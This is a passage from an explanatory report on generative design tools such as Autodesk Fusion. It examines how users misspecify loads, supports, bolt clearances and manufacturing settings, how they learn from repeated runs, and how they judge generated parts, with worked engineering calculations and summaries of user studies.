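Two master's students in the 2025 study confused the two ends of the bracket. The engine's weight enters the bracket at the bolts and leaves through the damper, so the loads should be applied at the bolts and the support placed at the damper. One student modelled the load case in reverse, and the solver produced an unstable structure. The other put the forces and constraints on the wrong sides and got a visibly weak part.

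Swapping the loads and supports matters here because the bracket has several bolt rings. If the user fixes all of them, the ground holds them in position relative to one another, and the design doesn't need material connecting them directly. If the rings carry loads instead, the part itself has to carry those forces to the damper. In a straight rod with one load and one support, the swap would make no difference to the stress, since the support pushes back as hard as the load pushes on it. The second student noticed the effect of fixing the rings, remarking that the solver hadn't considered building material between the three bolt connections.

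Amendate uses the same effect in its advice on torn-off regions. It suggests adding a load case that swaps the loads and supports, so that regions with no stress in one arrangement have some in the other.

Specifying a force in the opposite direction is a milder error. In a linear calculation, reversing every force reverses every displacement but doesn't change the compliance or the von Mises stress, which is the same in tension and compression. The solver would therefore produce the same shape. This no longer holds if other forces keep their original direction, or if the study includes a buckling limit, since slender members buckle only in compression.

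An error in the axis itself is more serious. Autodesk's *Force load in the Generative Design workspace* gives the default direction as perpendicular to the selected object. If the selected face is tilted and the load should act straight down, a user who accepts the default gets a part shaped for a force at the wrong angle.

### Load cases that nobody entered

A part usually meets more than one set of forces in use. Autodesk advises users to create a separate load case for each use, and notes that they may need experts to estimate the magnitudes. A brief may state only the main load case. One doctoral student in the 2025 study had no major trouble with the loads, but a question about alternative assumptions led the student to consider that a bracket on a ship "has to survive lateral loads". The engine pushes sideways as well as down when the ship rolls and pitches.

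In Saadi and Yang's interviews, a designer wanted a part that could survive being shaken and thrown off a building, but the tool accepted only static loads. The designer therefore entered six separate loads for each hole, perhaps one in each direction along the three axes. If so, the opposing loads needed to go into different load cases. Autodesk warns that equal and opposite forces on the same preserved body can cancel out within a single load case, and the solver then ignores them.

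An engineer can use a static load to represent a shock, but the correct size of that load depends on the part's stiffness. Suppose a mass drops from height h onto an elastic part that sinks by δ when the mass rests on it. If no energy is lost, the peak force is 1 + √(1 + 2h/δ) times the weight. For a drop of 10 millimetres and a δ of 0.1 millimetres, that is about 15 times the weight. If the solver returns a part twice as stiff, δ halves and the factor rises to about 21. The engineer therefore has to update the load and rerun the study for each new design. This calculation also leaves out vibration and the gradual damage that repeated loading causes.

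Missing load cases are a problem for any part, but more so for an optimised one. A conventional bracket usually has spare material, some of which happens to resist forces that nobody considered. An optimiser removes material that does little to resist the listed loads, which may include this spare material. The table below shows how much can be lost, using three simple bars with the same strength against vertical bending.

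| Cross-section (width × height) | Area | Strength against sideways bending, compared with the square bar |
|---|---|---|
| Square bar, 20 × 20 mm | 400 mm² | 100% |
| Upright strip, 5 × 40 mm | 200 mm² | 12.5% |
| Compromise, 7.9 × 31.7 mm | 252 mm² | 25% |

A designer who considers only the vertical load will prefer the upright strip, which carries that load with half the material. But the strip has only an eighth of the square bar's sideways strength and about a thirtieth of its sideways stiffness. The square bar's extra strength was an accident of its shape, and the engineer who chose it may never have thought about sideways forces.

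The effect is weaker in practice than in this example. Manufacturing limits and preserved geometry leave some material that the loads don't require, and a high safety factor leaves more. An engineer can also draw an upright strip by hand, since the risk comes from removing material efficiently. Generative tools make that much easier.

### Designing for several or uncertain loads

An engineer who knows about the sideways load can design for it without adding much material. The third bar in the table can carry either the full vertical load or a quarter of that load sideways. It uses 26% more material than the strip but 37% less than the square bar.

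For several load cases, the textbook stiffness problem becomes:

minimise Σ wᵢ **f**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ, subject to **K**(ρ)**u**ᵢ = **f**ᵢ for every load case i

The weight wᵢ sets how much each case counts, and the limit on material is unchanged. Because the objective is a sum, a part can do well overall and still be too flexible in a case with a small weight. Minimising the worst case instead of the sum avoids this, as does requiring the part to meet a stress limit in every case.

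Separate load cases don't cover forces that act together. The third bar reaches its stress limit under the vertical load alone and under the sideways load alone. If both loads act at once, the stresses add up to twice the limit at one corner of the cross-section. The engineer needs another load case that combines the two loads.

The same approach can handle loads that the engineer knows only within a range. For example, the force on a connection might be anything up to 12,000 newtons up or down and up to 3,000 newtons either way along each horizontal axis. These limits form a box with eight corners. In a linear calculation, compliance and von Mises stress are highest at a corner, because a load partway between two others never produces a higher value than the worse of the two. If no other loads act, opposite corners give equal values, so four load cases cover every force in the box. Buckling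 can break this symmetry, and the engineer would then need all eight.

If the engineer can describe the uncertainty statistically, the average compliance also takes a convenient form:

average compliance = **f̄**·**K**⁻¹**f̄** + Σ **s**ᵢ·**K**⁻¹**s**ᵢ

The vector **f̄** is the average load, and each **s**ᵢ is an independent variation, one standard deviation in size. Each term is the compliance under one load, so the uncertainty has the same effect as a set of extra load cases. A sideways force that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 3,000 newtons counts as a sideways load of 3,000 newtons. A design that ignores this force because it averages zero would be as weak as the upright strip. Optimising the average compliance still doesn't guarantee that the part will survive a rare extreme load. The worst-case version is better suited to that.

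Extra load cases take more work to set up and can make a failed run harder to diagnose. In the forum thread *Unable to get generative design studies to converge*, a user with 24 load cases spent about a week on a study that kept failing, and nobody in the thread established the cause. According to the error message, regions had separated because they weren't load-bearing, but the user believed every region had a large force or an important constraint.

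None of these methods corrects a wrong support. The derivation for a fixed face holds for any value of **f**₂, so a force applied to that face drops out of every load case, however many the engineer adds. A surplus support carries part of the load in every case that includes it. A unit error in the limits of a load range makes the range wrong too. The engineer also has to know that a force exists before giving it a range, so someone who doesn't think of the ship's motion will leave it out of the uncertain loads as well.

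## Errors in specifying clearances, size and manufacture

A part can be impossible to bolt on even when its loads and supports are specified correctly. In the 2025 bracket study, six of the 20 designers left too little room around the bolts and five exceeded the permitted dimensions. No designer made both errors, so 11 had a spatial fault in their best part, although 15 of the 20 had some form of help.

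Gmeiner and colleagues class bolt clearance as an implicit requirement because the brief didn't mention it. The starter file contained the size limits, but two of the five unsupported designers exceeded them, so stating a requirement evidently doesn't guarantee that designers will pass it on to the solver.

### Why the solver fills unmarked space

According to Autodesk, when the software generates designs, it ignores any body that the user hasn't assigned a geometry type. A user who models a bolt and a wrench without assigning them types can therefore see both on the screen and still get a bracket that runs through them.

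Leaving out an obstacle also tends to improve the figures that the user sees. In the optimisation problem, an obstacle sets the density of every element it covers to zero. Without that condition, the solver has more layouts to choose from, and all the earlier ones are still available. For the same loads, supports and volume of material, the lowest possible compliance C therefore satisfies:

C (without the obstacle) ≤ C (with the obstacle)

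Real solvers only approximate this minimum, but a bracket that blocks its own bolts will usually be at least as stiff or as light as one that doesn't. The effect is probably strongest beside the bolt, where the load enters the part. Nearby elements deform a lot, so extra material there is especially useful.

The most obvious requirements are the easiest to lose in this way. Forces and mass limits need numbers, so someone writes them down and the user can copy them into a field. Nobody writes that the bolts must fit, because any engineer would assume it. The 64-year-old contractor in the 2023 study told Gmeiner and colleagues that the software could have saved him time by detecting the connection points and asking, "Can you actually get a bolt in there?"

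### The space around one bolt

McClelland's guide gives dimensions for a quarter-inch bolt (6.35 millimetres) with a washer 0.468 inches across. It adds 0.14 inches to the washer's diameter, which makes the obstacle 0.608 inches wide. Of the added width, 0.125 inches is the diameter of the milling cutter, because a round tool leaves a rounded corner at the foot of a wall and the washer has to sit flat inside that corner. The rest allows for error in the hole's position.

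This width may not be enough for the tool. A standard hexagonal head on a quarter-inch bolt takes a 7/16-inch wrench, so its opposite corners are 0.4375 × 2/√3 ≈ 0.505 inches apart. A socket with walls 0.06 inches thick would need about 0.625 inches, slightly more than the obstacle provides. A screw that takes a hex key in its head avoids this problem, because the key needs no room around the head. The engineer has to know which fastener the mechanic will use before choosing the width.

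| Space to keep free | Size for a quarter-inch bolt | Likely result if the user omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | Its full length | The solver closes the hole |
| Washer, with machining allowances | 0.608 in across | The washer doesn't sit flat |
| Hexagonal head | 0.505 in across the corners | The head doesn't fit or can't turn |
| Socket around the head | About 0.625 in across | Nobody can tighten the bolt with a socket |
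| Path for the bolt | At least twice its length, or 2 in if the length is unknown | The bolt can't reach the hole |
| Path for the tool | Within 15 degrees of the bolt's axis | The tool can't reach the head |

If the user models only the bolt in its final position, the solver must keep the hole and the head clear, but it can put material directly above the head. The bolt then can't be inserted. A slightly larger obstacle might let a mechanic insert the bolt and start the thread by hand, but leave no room for a socket to tighten or later loosen it.

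The tool's path is harder to model than the bolt's. McClelland cites a Goddard limit of 15 degrees on the tool's angle. At that angle, the tool's centre line is 2 × tan 15° ≈ 0.54 inches from the bolt's axis at a point 2 inches along it. The obstacle is a straight cylinder that extends only 0.304 inches from the axis, so it doesn't reserve space for a tilted tool. If the tool can only reach the bolt at an angle, the user has to model that route.

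Fusion has a feature for making these shapes, but its default obstacle doesn't cover the whole bolt. Autodesk's *Connector Obstacle tool (Edit Model)* explains that the feature creates only the hole unless the user selects "Bolt Head" and "Tool Clearance". The instructor in Autodesk's *Create obstacle geometry for motor mounts* turns on both options, sets the head diameter to 20 millimetres and makes the shaft at least 60 millimetres long.

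One student in the 2025 study had already specified bolt clearances when a question about servicing prompted them to check the preview again. The student realised that "you'd need enough clearance for the socket" and added more obstacle geometry. A designer whom Saadi and Yang interviewed added clearance for a screwdriver after thinking about how to assemble the product. Both allowed space for the tool only after considering how someone would work on the part.

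### Extending the obstacle past the joint

The contractor suggested a simple remedy while later guiding an undergraduate through the bracket task. When a design touched the bolt's obstacle, he told the undergraduate to make the obstacle "really long", continuing back past the connection to the ship. At one point, the undergraduate accepted a bracket even though he couldn't see the bolt fitting.

Autodesk's *Activity 4* teaches the same method by having the user extend the obstacles above four bolt holes to 65 millimetres. Otherwise, material could grow over the top and block both the bolts and the tool. The longer obstacles leave open channels because they extend out of the region where the part may grow. If an obstacle ends inside that region, the solver can close off its end.

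The channel is an obstacle that removes possible layouts, so a long one may force the solver to route material around it and make the part heavier. It also reserves space only within the generated part, so the ship's hull could still block the mechanic.

Neighbouring parts also need their own obstacles. Activity 4 places a box 10 millimetres thick under the bracket so that nothing grows past the mounting face. For assemblies with several components, McClelland recommends testing the installation with a cheap plastic print or in virtual reality, which can expose a blocked route that nobody thought to model.

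### A size limit made of separate boxes

Designers in the 2023 study also tried to limit the bracket's overall size by placing simple boxes as obstacles around the permitted volume. Gmeiner and colleagues found that the solver often put unwanted material through the gaps between the boxes.

An obstacle excludes only the space it occupies. If six plates surround a box-shaped volume, the part may still occupy any gap along the twelve edges where the plates meet, and the space beyond the gap unless another obstacle covers it. The designers wanted the part to stay inside the volume, but their inputs only required it to stay out of certain boxes, so the resulting parts followed the inputs and still extended outside the volume.

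Most of the designers learned to clear the bolts, but many never specified the size limit correctly. One likely reason is that a bolt obstacle sits around a feature the user can see, while a size limit has to close on every side, and a single gap can make it fail. The undergraduate who produced the only successful bracket in 2023 complained about having to find "little tricks" to block the material.

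In PTC's CAD program Creo, by contrast, the user designates one body as the starting geometry and the final design stays inside it, according to PTC's *Design Spaces*. Because the boundary is a single body, it has no joints where the user could leave a gap. A Fusion user could get a similar result by cutting the permitted volume out of a larger block and marking the remaining shell as one obstacle.

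### Milling settings that nobody examined

Manufacturing settings also determine where material can go, and users can accept the defaults without making a decision. The unrestricted, additive and milling methods are already selected when the dialog opens, according to Autodesk's *Specify manufacturing methods in the Generative Design workspace*. In the 2023 study, a designer with more than 30 years in industry read through the milling values, including a minimum tool diameter of 10 millimetres, said he was "not really a tooling guy" and clicked OK.

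Autodesk's *3-axis and 5-axis milling parameters* defines the minimum tool diameter as the diameter of the smallest cutter the user plans to use. The shoulder length is how far the cutter extends, and the head diameter is the width of the assembly holding it. Together these values determine which pockets a machine can reach, because a deep, narrow pocket may be wide enough for the cutter but too narrow for the holder behind it.

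McClelland suggests a much smaller cutter, 3.175 millimetres across, for engineers who don't know what tooling they will have. The difference may be tiny or very large, depending on the shape. A cutter of radius r leaves a total area of (4 − π)r² uncut in the corners of a square pocket. In a pocket 20 millimetres wide, the 10-millimetre cutter leaves about 21 square millimetres, or 5% of the pocket's area, while the smaller one leaves about 0.5%. But the larger cutter can't make a slot 8 millimetres wide, so the solver has to widen the slot, fill it in or choose a different layout.

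A smaller value may produce a shape too fine for the workshop to make, so McClelland advises asking the person who will prepare the part for fabrication. The guide considers Fusion's default overhang angle and minimum thickness for 3D printing generally good, but the designer who clicked OK didn't know enough about milling to judge whether the defaults he accepted were suitable.

He was unlikely to find this out from the finished bracket. Gmeiner and colleagues report that designers often found it hard or impossible to trace a parameter's influence in the results. A thick rib or a bulky part can have several causes. The clearest test would be to run the study twice and change only the cutter, but a run could take hours, and the user would first have to suspect the cutter setting.

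Error messages help only in more extreme cases. Autodesk advises users to check their tool sizes, but the advice is on a help page about errors in generated designs, which users have little reason to read if their study finishes normally.

### Criteria without a field

Some requirements have no input field. In Saadi and Yang's interviews, these included appearance, moment of inertia and the size of individual features. The designers handled them by adjusting other inputs, choosing among the results or editing the geometry afterwards.

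Some designers supplied a starting shape to influence the silhouette. One interviewee described spending a long time tuning parameters so that the product would look as if generative design had made it. One designer rejected a finished version that would have saved a lot of weight, because it looked like badly cut pockets. In one project, appearance affected the design but was not an official objective, and the team presented the geometry as simply what fitted the constraints.

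Moment of inertia measures how strongly an object resists changes in its rotation. It is the sum of each piece of mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the axis. Moving 10 grams of material from 10 to 50 millimetres from the axis makes its contribution 25 times larger but leaves the part's mass unchanged, so the move does not improve a mass objective. One designer wanted more weight towards the outside but had no way to specify this, so they removed material from the centre, added it further out and checked the changes with FEA.

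The same designer disliked the result's asymmetry, which Fusion users can now prevent. Autodesk's *Symmetry plane in the Generative Design workspace* describes a command that produces symmetrical designs if the preserves and obstacles are symmetrical. Autodesk's *Leveraging advanced features Generative Design 2022* still listed symmetry as a preview feature, so designers can now enter more of what they need. A symmetry plane wouldn't have solved the other problem, though, because a symmetrical part can still have most of its mass near the centre.

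When the software has no setting for a requirement, users sometimes express it through a setting meant for something else. A presenter in Autodesk's *Generative Design Fusion Additive and Subtractive Manufacturing 2020* planned to use an additive process and needed a part without overhangs, so the presenter selected 2.5-axis milling, which should produce a shape without them. The choice was sensible, but a colleague who opened the study later could easily conclude that the part was meant to be milled, and might "correct" the setting.

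Manual edits create a similar problem. One of Saadi and Yang's interviewees needed the holes in a part to stay below a certain size and applied this limit at the final stage. Because the limit isn't in the design study's inputs, rerunning the study with a new load may produce oversized holes again, and someone has to remember to fix them.

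## How users discover missing criteria by running the tool

A designer who leaves a criterion out of the first run may notice the gap when the results come back. How likely that is depends on how the tool affects the designer's understanding of the problem. Gmeiner and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that automation makes designers less involved, so they explore the problem less. If so, engineers should work out the criteria before they open the tool. Saadi and Yang, however, conclude from their interviews that repeated runs teach designers what the problem is, which would make an early, rough run a good way to find missing criteria.

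### What six designers learned from repeated runs

Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers, whom they found through their own contacts and then through referrals. In interviews of about an hour, each explained how they had made one product with a generative tool. All had practised design for over five years, but some were fairly new to these tools.

| Background | Tool | Experience with the tool |
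|---|---|---|
| Industrial design | Fusion | Over 3 years |
| Mechanical engineering (two designers) | Fusion | Over 3 years |
| Industrial design | nTopology | 4–6 months |
| Architecture | Design Space Exploration | 1–2 years |
| Architecture | CATIA | 1–2 years |

The products ranged from small brackets and a robot chassis to furniture and large building structures. Saadi and Yang stopped after six interviews because the later ones no longer changed their model of the overall process. Besides the familiar steps, the model includes two things the software has no field for: the expertise the designer brings to every stage, and the better understanding the designer gains of the problem and its possible solutions.

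The loop often starts from rough figures. One designer calculated an upward force as mass times acceleration and approximated how far the product would deflect when it hit the ground. Another estimated that a stronger product would weigh three to four pounds more, and allowed four to five to be safe. According to Saadi and Yang, designers often settle the exact values by running the tool. This makes sense for a weight target, which designers can choose, but more runs won't correct a bad estimate of the landing force, which is a physical fact.

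Running the tool exposed omissions. One designer left some forces out of an early study and then realised, "oh, wait, we need those somewhere." In another case, the designer saw a feature that looked too thin to resist twisting and added loads at every hole, switch and mounting point.

Designers also learned which of their inputs mattered most. One found that a single thickness was sometimes "driving the whole design decision", because it stopped the optimiser from making the structure any lighter. Another had drawn a surface in the shape that seemed best for radiating heat, but many of the optimal surfaces were the other way round, because an obstacle kept the structure from getting thinner and this mattered more than the radiation.

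One designer went through 37 rounds of input changes before being satisfied. Another stopped at five results. Each required a demanding airflow simulation, and the five were enough to support the conclusion the designer wanted to draw.

Designers can leave the drawing to a generative tool without thinking less about the requirements, because setting up a study can itself make them think about the problem. One interviewee normally draws a beam first and works out the connection points last. With a generative tool, they start from the connection points and have to consider what is in the way, such as a wall the part can't pass through.

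These accounts show that learning by iteration happens, but not how often. Nobody tested the interviewees' understanding before and after iterating. Saadi and Yang write that designers can't gain this understanding through traditional methods. That claim goes further than their evidence supports, because they interviewed no comparison group. They suggest experiments on how learning through iteration helps.

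### The research behind the offloading argument

Gmeiner and colleagues support the opposite view with research from several fields, most of it only indirectly related to generative design. They cite Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a general psychology review, and Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which appeared 14 years before Autodesk released its generative tool. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, is about people without AI expertise writing prompts for language models. That task is more like instructing an agent that writes CAD code than filling in a solver's fields for loads and supports.

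Saadi and Yang summarise *A Cautionary Tale about the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, as finding that AI assistance improved the initial performance of weak teams but harmed strong ones. They explain that the AI increased the designers' cognitive load and that designers misinterpreted its suggestions. This is a good reason to worry about AI in design teams, but a higher cognitive load is nearly the opposite of offloading, in which people have too little to think about.

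*A Comparison of the Cognitive Actions of Designers* (Tünger and Taşlı Pektaş, 2020) provides the most specific evidence on exploration. It compares how students designed in Rhinoceros, where they modelled geometry directly, and in Grasshopper, where they built a network of operations that produced the geometry. The students described their thinking afterwards, and the researchers coded the individual cognitive actions. In Grasshopper, the students worked from the top down and produced fewer fundamentally different designs. In Rhinoceros, they set more goals, looked at their designs more and paid more attention to how people would use the product.

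This fits the concern that entering parameters narrows exploration. But Tünger and Taşlı Pektaş also found that participants performed more cognitive actions per minute in Grasshopper, because they had to think about an algorithm as well as a shape. Their attention had shifted, which doesn't mean they were less involved. Grasshopper users also define the geometry themselves, whereas a generative solver determines where the material goes. And the sample was very small, since the article builds on Tünger's master's thesis, *Comparing designers' cognitive behaviors in geometry-based and parametric 3D modeling environments*, which studied six design students.

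People also discover criteria along the way when they work parametrically. *Facilitating the Parametric Definition of Geometric Properties in Programming-Based CAD* (2024) describes people modelling in OpenSCAD, where users define shapes by writing code. All of them began by setting up parameters, and some tried to anticipate every parameter the model would need. Whether or not they had tried this, they often added more as the design progressed. They could do so easily because they were building the shape themselves, piece by piece.

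### Delegating one objective to the tool

The controlled experiment in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024) shows more directly what people do with the attention that a generative tool frees up. Each of the 34 participants worked once with a generative tool and once without, on a design task that had one measurable objective and one that was a matter of judgement, such as appearance.

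The designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered more of the objective space, the range of combinations of scores on the two objectives. Participants said they could concentrate on the qualitative objective because they had delegated the quantitative one to the tool.

However, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, *Generative Design Tools* (Saadi, 2024), reports that designs made without the tool had significantly higher quantitative performance, the objective participants delegated when they used it. The journal article's abstract omits this result. Every participant worked both with and without the tool, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the gap. Participants may have knowingly given up some performance for a better-looking design, or they may have paid too little attention to the objective they had delegated. Hall's students did better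 with generative design than without it, so the effect on quality probably depends on the task.

The experiment gives each view some support. People saw a wider range of solutions with the tool, but they did worse on the goal they had delegated. Saadi and colleagues told participants what the objectives were, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing more solutions helps people notice that the problem statement leaves something out.

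### How students explained their choice of a bicycle wheel

*A Study on Generative Design Reasoning and Students' Divergent and Convergent Thinking* (Brown, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) looked at how beginners reason about generated designs in an introductory design course with 94 students. Near the end of the semester, students used Fusion to generate frames for a bicycle wheel under given constraints and loads, compared the results, chose one and explained the choice in writing. Sixty-one submitted complete answers. Many of the others skipped the assignment because the course let them drop one.

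Two researchers rated the explanations as low-level (26%), moderate (39%) or sophisticated (34%). In low-level explanations, students named features without weighing them. In sophisticated ones, they weighed the features and connected their choice to real use. One student in the top group accepted a heavier wheel with a high safety factor because the part protects the rider.

The students mostly cited criteria that the software and the assignment had presented to them. They cited mass or volume in 41 of the 61 explanations, the safety factor in 41, and appearance in 35. They cited the manufacturing process in only five, and functionality or reproducibility in another five. Only three students weighed the advantages of their chosen design against its disadvantages. The rest listed only its advantages or compared them with another design's faults.

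Brown and colleagues also tested whether general thinking skills predict this kind of reasoning. To measure divergent thinking, they gave students three minutes to list creative uses for a box. The originality of the answers did not correlate significantly with reasoning level (ρ = −0.06 among 48 students), although a sample this size could easily miss a weak relationship. To measure convergent thinking, they asked students to identify objects in 60 heavily degraded pictures. The moderate group got about 24 right and the low group about 15, a significant difference. The sophisticated group didn't differ significantly from either. They ran four such comparisons on data from 32 students, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

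The pattern in the explanations is more informative than the correlations. A student who compares designs only by the numbers on the screen is unlikely to discover a criterion that has no number. The tool may not be the cause. The study had no comparison group working without it, and Brown and colleagues note that beginners weigh options in much the same way in conventional design.

### What another run can reveal

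Repeated runs are a good way to find out how much a criterion matters, provided that someone has entered it. Suppose the solver looks for the lowest mass that satisfies a set of limits:

minimise m(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i

Here x describes the shape, m is its mass, gᵢ is a quantity such as displacement, and bᵢ is the largest value the user allows for it. If the user raises bᵢ by a small amount Δ, the lowest possible mass falls by about λᵢΔ, so λᵢ measures how strongly limit i restricts the design. It is zero for a limit that the design doesn't reach.

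For example, suppose that allowing 1.1 millimetres of displacement instead of 1.0 reduces the mass from 400 to 390 grams. Then λ is about 100 grams per millimetre. If relaxing the buckling limit changes nothing, that limit isn't affecting the part. A designer who compares runs like this can find the one thickness that determines the design without knowing the mathematics.

A requirement that nobody entered has no λ. If the load cases leave out the ship's sideways motion, the user can vary every input in the study and learn nothing about how much resisting that motion would worsen the result. To discover the omission, the user has to compare the result with something outside the model, usually their own knowledge of how the part will work.

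Some missing criteria are easier to discover this way than others. Anyone who thinks of the bolt can see that its hole is blocked, but a bracket that is too weak sideways may look normal. The 2023 bracket results partly fit this pattern, since designers corrected the bolt clearances more often than the loads. The size limit fits less well, because many designers never got it right even though an oversized part is easy to see.

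Even a result that looks wrong may not show which input is to blame. In a linear calculation, the stress at any point is the force F multiplied by s, the stress that one newton would cause there. With yield strength σ and required safety factor n, the part has to satisfy:

F·s ≤ σ/n, or s ≤ σ/(nF)

The force and the safety factor appear only as the product nF. If no other limit affects the design, a study with a force of 1,000 newtons and a safety factor of 4 therefore produces the same shape as one with 2,000 newtons and a factor of 2. A designer who doesn't know this may lower the safety factor to slim down a part whose load was wrong, instead of checking the values entered.

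Comparisons between runs work best when the user changes one input at a time. Even then, small differences can mislead because the solver's results vary. In their 2025 study, Gmeiner and colleagues asked each participant for three designs, partly to compensate for this variation.

### Half an hour or a few seconds

Gmeiner and colleagues see slow solvers as a major barrier to trial and error. The table compares only the wait for results, which was half an hour for the Fusion runs in their 2025 study and 5 to 180 seconds for SimuLearn, the bottle-holder tool from 2023.

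| Testing | 30 minutes per run | 180 seconds per run | 5 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting run, then one change to each of eight inputs | 4.5 hours | 27 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 37 rounds of changes | 18.5 hours | 1 hour 51 minutes | About 3 minutes |

When each run takes half an hour, even the first of these tests takes most of a working day. People are then likely to change several inputs at once, which makes it harder to learn from the result. Fusion's optional preview can catch some mistakes before the full run.

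Participants in the 2025 study had almost no chance to learn by iterating, because those who reran the solver saw the new designs only after the exit interview. The unsupported group's low scores therefore mainly measure how well people specify a part before they have seen many results. They don't contradict a designer's report of learning a great deal over 37 rounds.

Researchers are developing faster tools. *TopoStyle* (2026) builds diffusion models, a type of generative neural network, into 3D modelling software so that users can explore trade-offs between performance and appearance more interactively. But speed helps less if the results are unreliable. The network in *Optimize Any Topology*, for example, often fails, so a user who sees an odd shape can't be sure whether the inputs or the network caused it.

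People also don't always use the extra runs that a fast tool allows. Gmeiner and colleagues found in 2023 that all the SimuLearn users quickly learned to adjust the grids by hand and simulate the result. SimuLearn could also optimise a grid automatically or suggest changes, but only two of the seven designers could work with these features at the first attempt. The others couldn't make sense of the output, even when they had used the features correctly, and went back to working by hand, although another try would have taken a few minutes at most.

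Fast results were more useful when the user asked what had caused them. The 64-year-old contractor was startled by how a grid deformed, suspected gravity, and then wondered whether he had made the object too big. This was a sensible guess, because if a beam keeps its proportions, its sag under its own weight grows with the square of its length. A beam twice as long sags four times as far. Simulating a smaller grid would have tested the idea almost immediately. Researchers have since tried to use prompts to encourage users, among other habits, to explain results to themselves in this way.

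### Two users who tested the tools on purpose

All the designers in the 2023 study used trial and error, but Gmeiner and colleagues single out two who experimented systematically from early on. Both changed parameter values to see what would happen and recorded what each value produced.

A 33-year-old industrial designer using SimuLearn found that her first sketches weren't feasible with the shape-changing material, so she tried extreme grid shapes instead, such as one with one corner folded up and another folded down. She took many screenshots to learn that "if I do this, then it's gonna behave like that". Extreme inputs are useful for this because their effects are easy to see and they quickly show where the tool stops working. She was one of the two designers who could use the optimisation features straight away, and Gmeiner and colleagues describe her bottle holder as promising.

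The other was the contractor, who experimented with Fusion's parameters in the bracket task. His bracket still failed both checks. He could learn from his tests how Fusion responded to a given input, but not whether the input matched the engine.

A test with a known answer can reveal some of users' misunderstandings of Fusion. Suppose someone designing a bracket wants to know how the software treats a force applied to several faces. They can test it on a straight rod in tension, made of an alloy that yields at 270 megapascals. The rod needs a cross-section of 100 square millimetres to carry 9,000 newtons with a safety factor of 3. The designer selects three faces at one end, enters 9,000 newtons and minimises the mass. If Fusion returns a rod with a cross-section of about 300 square millimetres, it has applied the full force to each face, and the designer knows to divide the load among the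 faces when designing the bracket.

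## How users judge generated designs and when they defer to the tool

When a generative run finishes, the user has about twenty shapes to choose from, each with calculated figures such as its mass and safety factor. Many of the shapes look unlike anything the user would have drawn. The user has to pick one and decide whether any is good enough to make. Comparing the shapes helps the user choose, but it can't reveal a fault they all share.

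### By eye, chart, analysis and prototype

The designers whom Saadi and Yang interviewed looked first for features that seemed wrong. One passed over a result because of necking, a local narrowing, that looked "kind of suspicious" and "just didn't match my intuition". In another case, the designer was "skeptical that" some features of the selected design "were thick enough" and thickened them by hand. Saadi and Yang don't report whether the neck would have broken or whether the thin features needed more material, so these remarks show how practising designers decide but not how often they are right.

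A neck in a generated part can be a sign that the user has specified the supports wrongly. An arm needs little material where the bending moment is small, so a solver will often narrow it there. In the earlier example, an arm sticks out 200 millimetres from a wall, with 1,000 newtons pressing on its midpoint. If the user has wrongly fixed the far end too, the calculated bending moment falls to zero 50 millimetres from the wall, and the solver can leave a neck at that point. The real arm, held only at the wall, has a moment of 50 newton-metres there, half its maximum, so an engineer who expects it to bend at the neck is right to be suspicious. But if something rigid holds the far end, the same neck is good design. The engineer's suspicion shows that the shape doesn't match their own idea of how the part is held, and either could be wrong.

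Designers also plotted the results to compare designs. A chart of mass against safety factor makes it easy to discard any design that is both heavier and weaker than another. However, choosing the design with the best value tends to select one whose error makes it look better than it is. Suppose twenty designs all have a true safety factor of 3, and the solver's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be about 9% too high, or nearly 3.3. A more accurate analysis of the chosen design would correct most of this error.

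One interviewee exported the model for a separate finite element analysis and checked the von Mises stresses to see "how good or bad" it was. Another relied on prototypes and on how comfortable consumers found the product, because the alternatives looked almost the same on the screen. One designer had knowingly chosen a less efficient result because they expected, from experience, that it would be easier to manufacture.

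Designers have to stop checking at some point. One said they adjusted the setup values as well as they could and then "trusted at that point" that the design was fine. Saadi and Yang observe that designers may not fully understand how the tool arrived at its results, so accepting a result requires some trust in the tool and in their own setup.

### Doubts that designers left unresolved

The newcomers in Gmeiner and colleagues' 2023 bracket study also noticed many oddities, including surface bumps, holes and slightly twisted geometry, but they often couldn't tell whether these features had a purpose or came from an algorithmic glitch. Comparing several results might have helped. A hole that recurs in designs for different materials probably has a structural purpose, while a bump that appears in only one is more likely to be a glitch.

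Some designers struggled to trace a fault to a parameter and were also reluctant to fix the geometry directly. A master's student in mechanical engineering worried that any change to the mesh would alter the stress there. He left the shape alone because, he said, "I knew that was optimized for my loads and my material".

His worry was reasonable. For a rectangular arm of width b and depth h, a bending moment M causes a maximum stress of 6M/(bh²), so doubling the depth cuts the stress to a quarter if the moment stays the same. But a thin strut inside a bracket may instead have to bend as far as the stiffer material around it moves. If that material bends the strut to a curvature κ, the maximum stress is Eκh/2, where E is the stiffness of the strut's material, so doubling the depth doubles the stress. Thickening a member by intuition can therefore weaken it, and an engineer should rerun the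 analysis after the edit.

But the student's bracket failed both the structural and the shape checks, so he had less reason to protect the design than he thought. "Optimised" means that the solver found a good answer for the inputs it received, and if the load is wrong, there is no special reason to leave the resulting shape alone. Willingness to edit didn't guarantee a sound part either, since the designer who refined his bracket by hand was satisfied with it even though its bolt holes were blocked.

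By contrast, a civil engineering student distrusted the tool's figures. While evaluating a generated bracket, he called one region thick, then changed his mind and doubted that it could hold the weight. The software gave a safety factor of five, which he said "just seems ridiculous to me". Gmeiner and colleagues later found that the bracket he submitted was too weak. His suspicion was consistent with that finding, although he may have submitted a different shape from the one he was evaluating.

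He could have tested it with a short calculation. Suppose a force of 4,000 newtons acts 50 millimetres from a section of the bracket that is 10 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres deep. The moment is 200 newton-metres, and the formula above gives a stress of 300 megapascals. An aluminium alloy that yields at 270 megapascals would fail at that stress, whereas a safety factor of five implies a stress of 54 megapascals. Rough estimates like this can easily be wrong by half, but a more than fivefold discrepancy is too large to blame on the approximation, so the engineer should recheck the loads and supports.

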